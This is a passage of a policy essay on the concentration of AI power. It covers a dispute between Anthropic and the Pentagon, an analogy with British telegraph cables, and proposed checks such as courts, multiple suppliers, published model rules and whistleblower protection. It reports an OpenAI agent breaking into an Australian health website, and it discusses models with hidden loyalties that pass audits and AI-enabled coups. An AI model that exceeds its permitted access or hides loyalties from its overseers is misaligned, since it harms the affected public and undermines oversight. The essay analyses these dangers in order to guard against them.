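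The department had some reason to worry. A developer that secretly built its own preferences into a military model would be acting much like the plotters in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Michael also said that Anthropic had wanted the department to call it in real time for exceptions to its limits, which would be unworkable in a battle.

But the evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its models was thin. Lin found it undisputed that the company can't alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model first. The government's lawyers eventually argued that the real danger was a tampered update. If the department still didn't trust the company, it could have made an ordinary business decision to buy from someone else, and Amodei had offered to help with the change. Forbidding thousands of other companies to deal with Anthropic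 at all was much closer to punishment.

In the dispute, Hegseth also told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it. Having several suppliers is a good protection for an elected government against a company that wants to dictate policy. But it also meant that Anthropic's refusal couldn't prevent mass surveillance if a competitor was willing to help. Only a law on how the government itself may use AI could reliably prevent it.

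Going to court helped Anthropic, but slowly and only in part. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her within four weeks. The Washington court refused an emergency pause in April and ruled against Anthropic in September. A smaller company might have given in long before then.

### Britain's telegraph cables

An essay by the blogger aashishreddy compares concentrated AI with Britain's control of undersea telegraph cables. Britain's advantage came from expensive infrastructure and things its rivals lacked, including repair ships and relay stations across its empire. Everyone wanted to use the largest network, which made it larger still. Britain could set the rules without a treaty because it could favor or block users through routes, prices and censorship.

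Hours after declaring war in August 1914, Britain cut Germany's undersea cables. Many German messages then had to travel over routes where Britain could read or block them. In 1917 British codebreakers intercepted the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany proposed an alliance with Mexico. Its publication helped bring the United States into the war.

But each use of this power gave other countries a reason to escape it. After the Boer War began in 1899, Britain censored telegrams to southern Africa, which made France and Germany more determined to lay their own cables. The British share of the world's cables fell from about two thirds in 1892 to half in 1923, according to the historian Daniel Headrick. Radio then let countries bypass cables altogether. By the late 1920s, shortwave radio was so much cheaper than cable that Britain arranged for its cable and radio companies to merge to keep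 the cables in business.

Countries that depend on American models are in a similar position. In June 2026 a letter from one American agency to Anthropic was enough to cut foreign customers off from Claude Fable 5. These countries have better substitutes than Germany had in 1914, since the best open-weight models are only months behind. American pressure on other countries may therefore weaken much faster than Britain's did, especially if Washington uses it often.

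The comparison with British cables is less reassuring about coups. Britain's rivals had decades to build alternatives, but a group using a leading AI model to seize power would need to stay ahead only until it had done so. A leading model can also help build its successor, whereas the cables did not help Britain invent better ones.

### By what right?

Power can also be objectionable when its holders use it well. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere about the dangers of AI but doesn't think he should decide how fast it advances. Amodei's own company, Anthropic, is leading the race he wants to slow, and Karpf argues that his proposals all benefit the company and will change if they get in its way. Karpf also doubts that outside evaluators will work without government enforcement. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited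 Enron before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal.

Karpf overstates his case when he describes Amodei as wanting the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei has asked for binding laws. But Karpf's main objection doesn't depend on Amodei's motives. Voters can't remove the head of a company, however wise he is. If a legislature set the pace after hearing from people outside the industry, the same slowdown would be much easier to justify.

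An American law would still leave out other countries. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that other countries were absent when American executives and President Trump agreed on their safety accord in September. One of OpenAI's agents had broken into the website of Australia's public health system in June. The company learned of this in August but didn't tell the Australian government until September 10, when it wrote to a public mailbox. Under the accord, no public authority in any country receives the companies' safety reports. Görgen adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are planning their own standards body, which might define how companies report such incidents.

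Unlike the EU, most countries have too small a market to set conditions for American laboratories on their own. A duty to inform any affected government promptly would be a modest improvement and would need no new international organization, but it would not give those governments a vote.

### Would it be safer to spread the power out?

Giving many more organizations frontier models would make it harder for any one of them to dominate, but it would create other dangers. If one of 100 groups uses its model to try to seize power, the other 99 can resist. But if the models can design biological weapons, one group is enough to start an epidemic, and the others may be unable to stop it. Dispersal is therefore much better protection against coups than against weapons that favor the attacker.

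Supporters of the few-actors argument can also reply that concentrated power is easier to control by law, since courts and auditors can keep three laboratories in check but not thousands. This reply is persuasive when the danger comes from a company, but weaker when it comes from the government, because officials would have to enforce limits on themselves. Courts and legislatures would then need enough independence to refuse what those officials want.

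So the better answer is probably to keep the rules for a few firms and build in checks, each aimed at a particular danger.

| Check | Danger it mainly addresses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow legal powers | Officials using safety rules for surveillance, favoritism or punishment | Pressure through contracts or private threats |
| Courts | Punishment without a good reason | Slow, and no help if a company quietly gives in |
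| Several laboratories | One group's exclusive access, or a company's veto over government | A government may need only one willing supplier |
| Published model rules | AI that openly obeys one leader | Secret loyalties, and special versions with other rules |
| Whistleblower protection | Secret loyalties and hidden deals | Useless if nobody honest knows |

A law could keep the government's power narrow by letting it stop a model only for listed dangers and with a judge's approval, as Anthropic's draft bill would. The law could also forbid officials from using information from safety inspections for anything else.

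Davidson and his coauthors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If three laboratories each supplied a third of an army's systems and one laboratory's models had a secret loyalty, the other two thirds could still resist. This works only if the laboratories' models don't share a hidden flaw.

Published rules should state that a model will not help anyone, including its own developer and the head of state, seize power illegally. They should also cover versions made for governments. The Pentagon used a dedicated version of Claude with looser terms than the public one, so the public rules might have been a poor guide to how it behaved. Outside auditors would still have to check how laboratories train their models, because a model with a secret loyalty could appear to follow every published rule.

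California's law protects AI lab employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk, but it defines that risk by deaths, injuries and property damage. It may not clearly protect an engineer who discovers that a model secretly favors the chief executive, so lawmakers could add this case. If each person in the ten-person plot described earlier has a 1% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. If better protection raised each person's chance to 10%, the chance that at least one speaks up would rise to about 65%.
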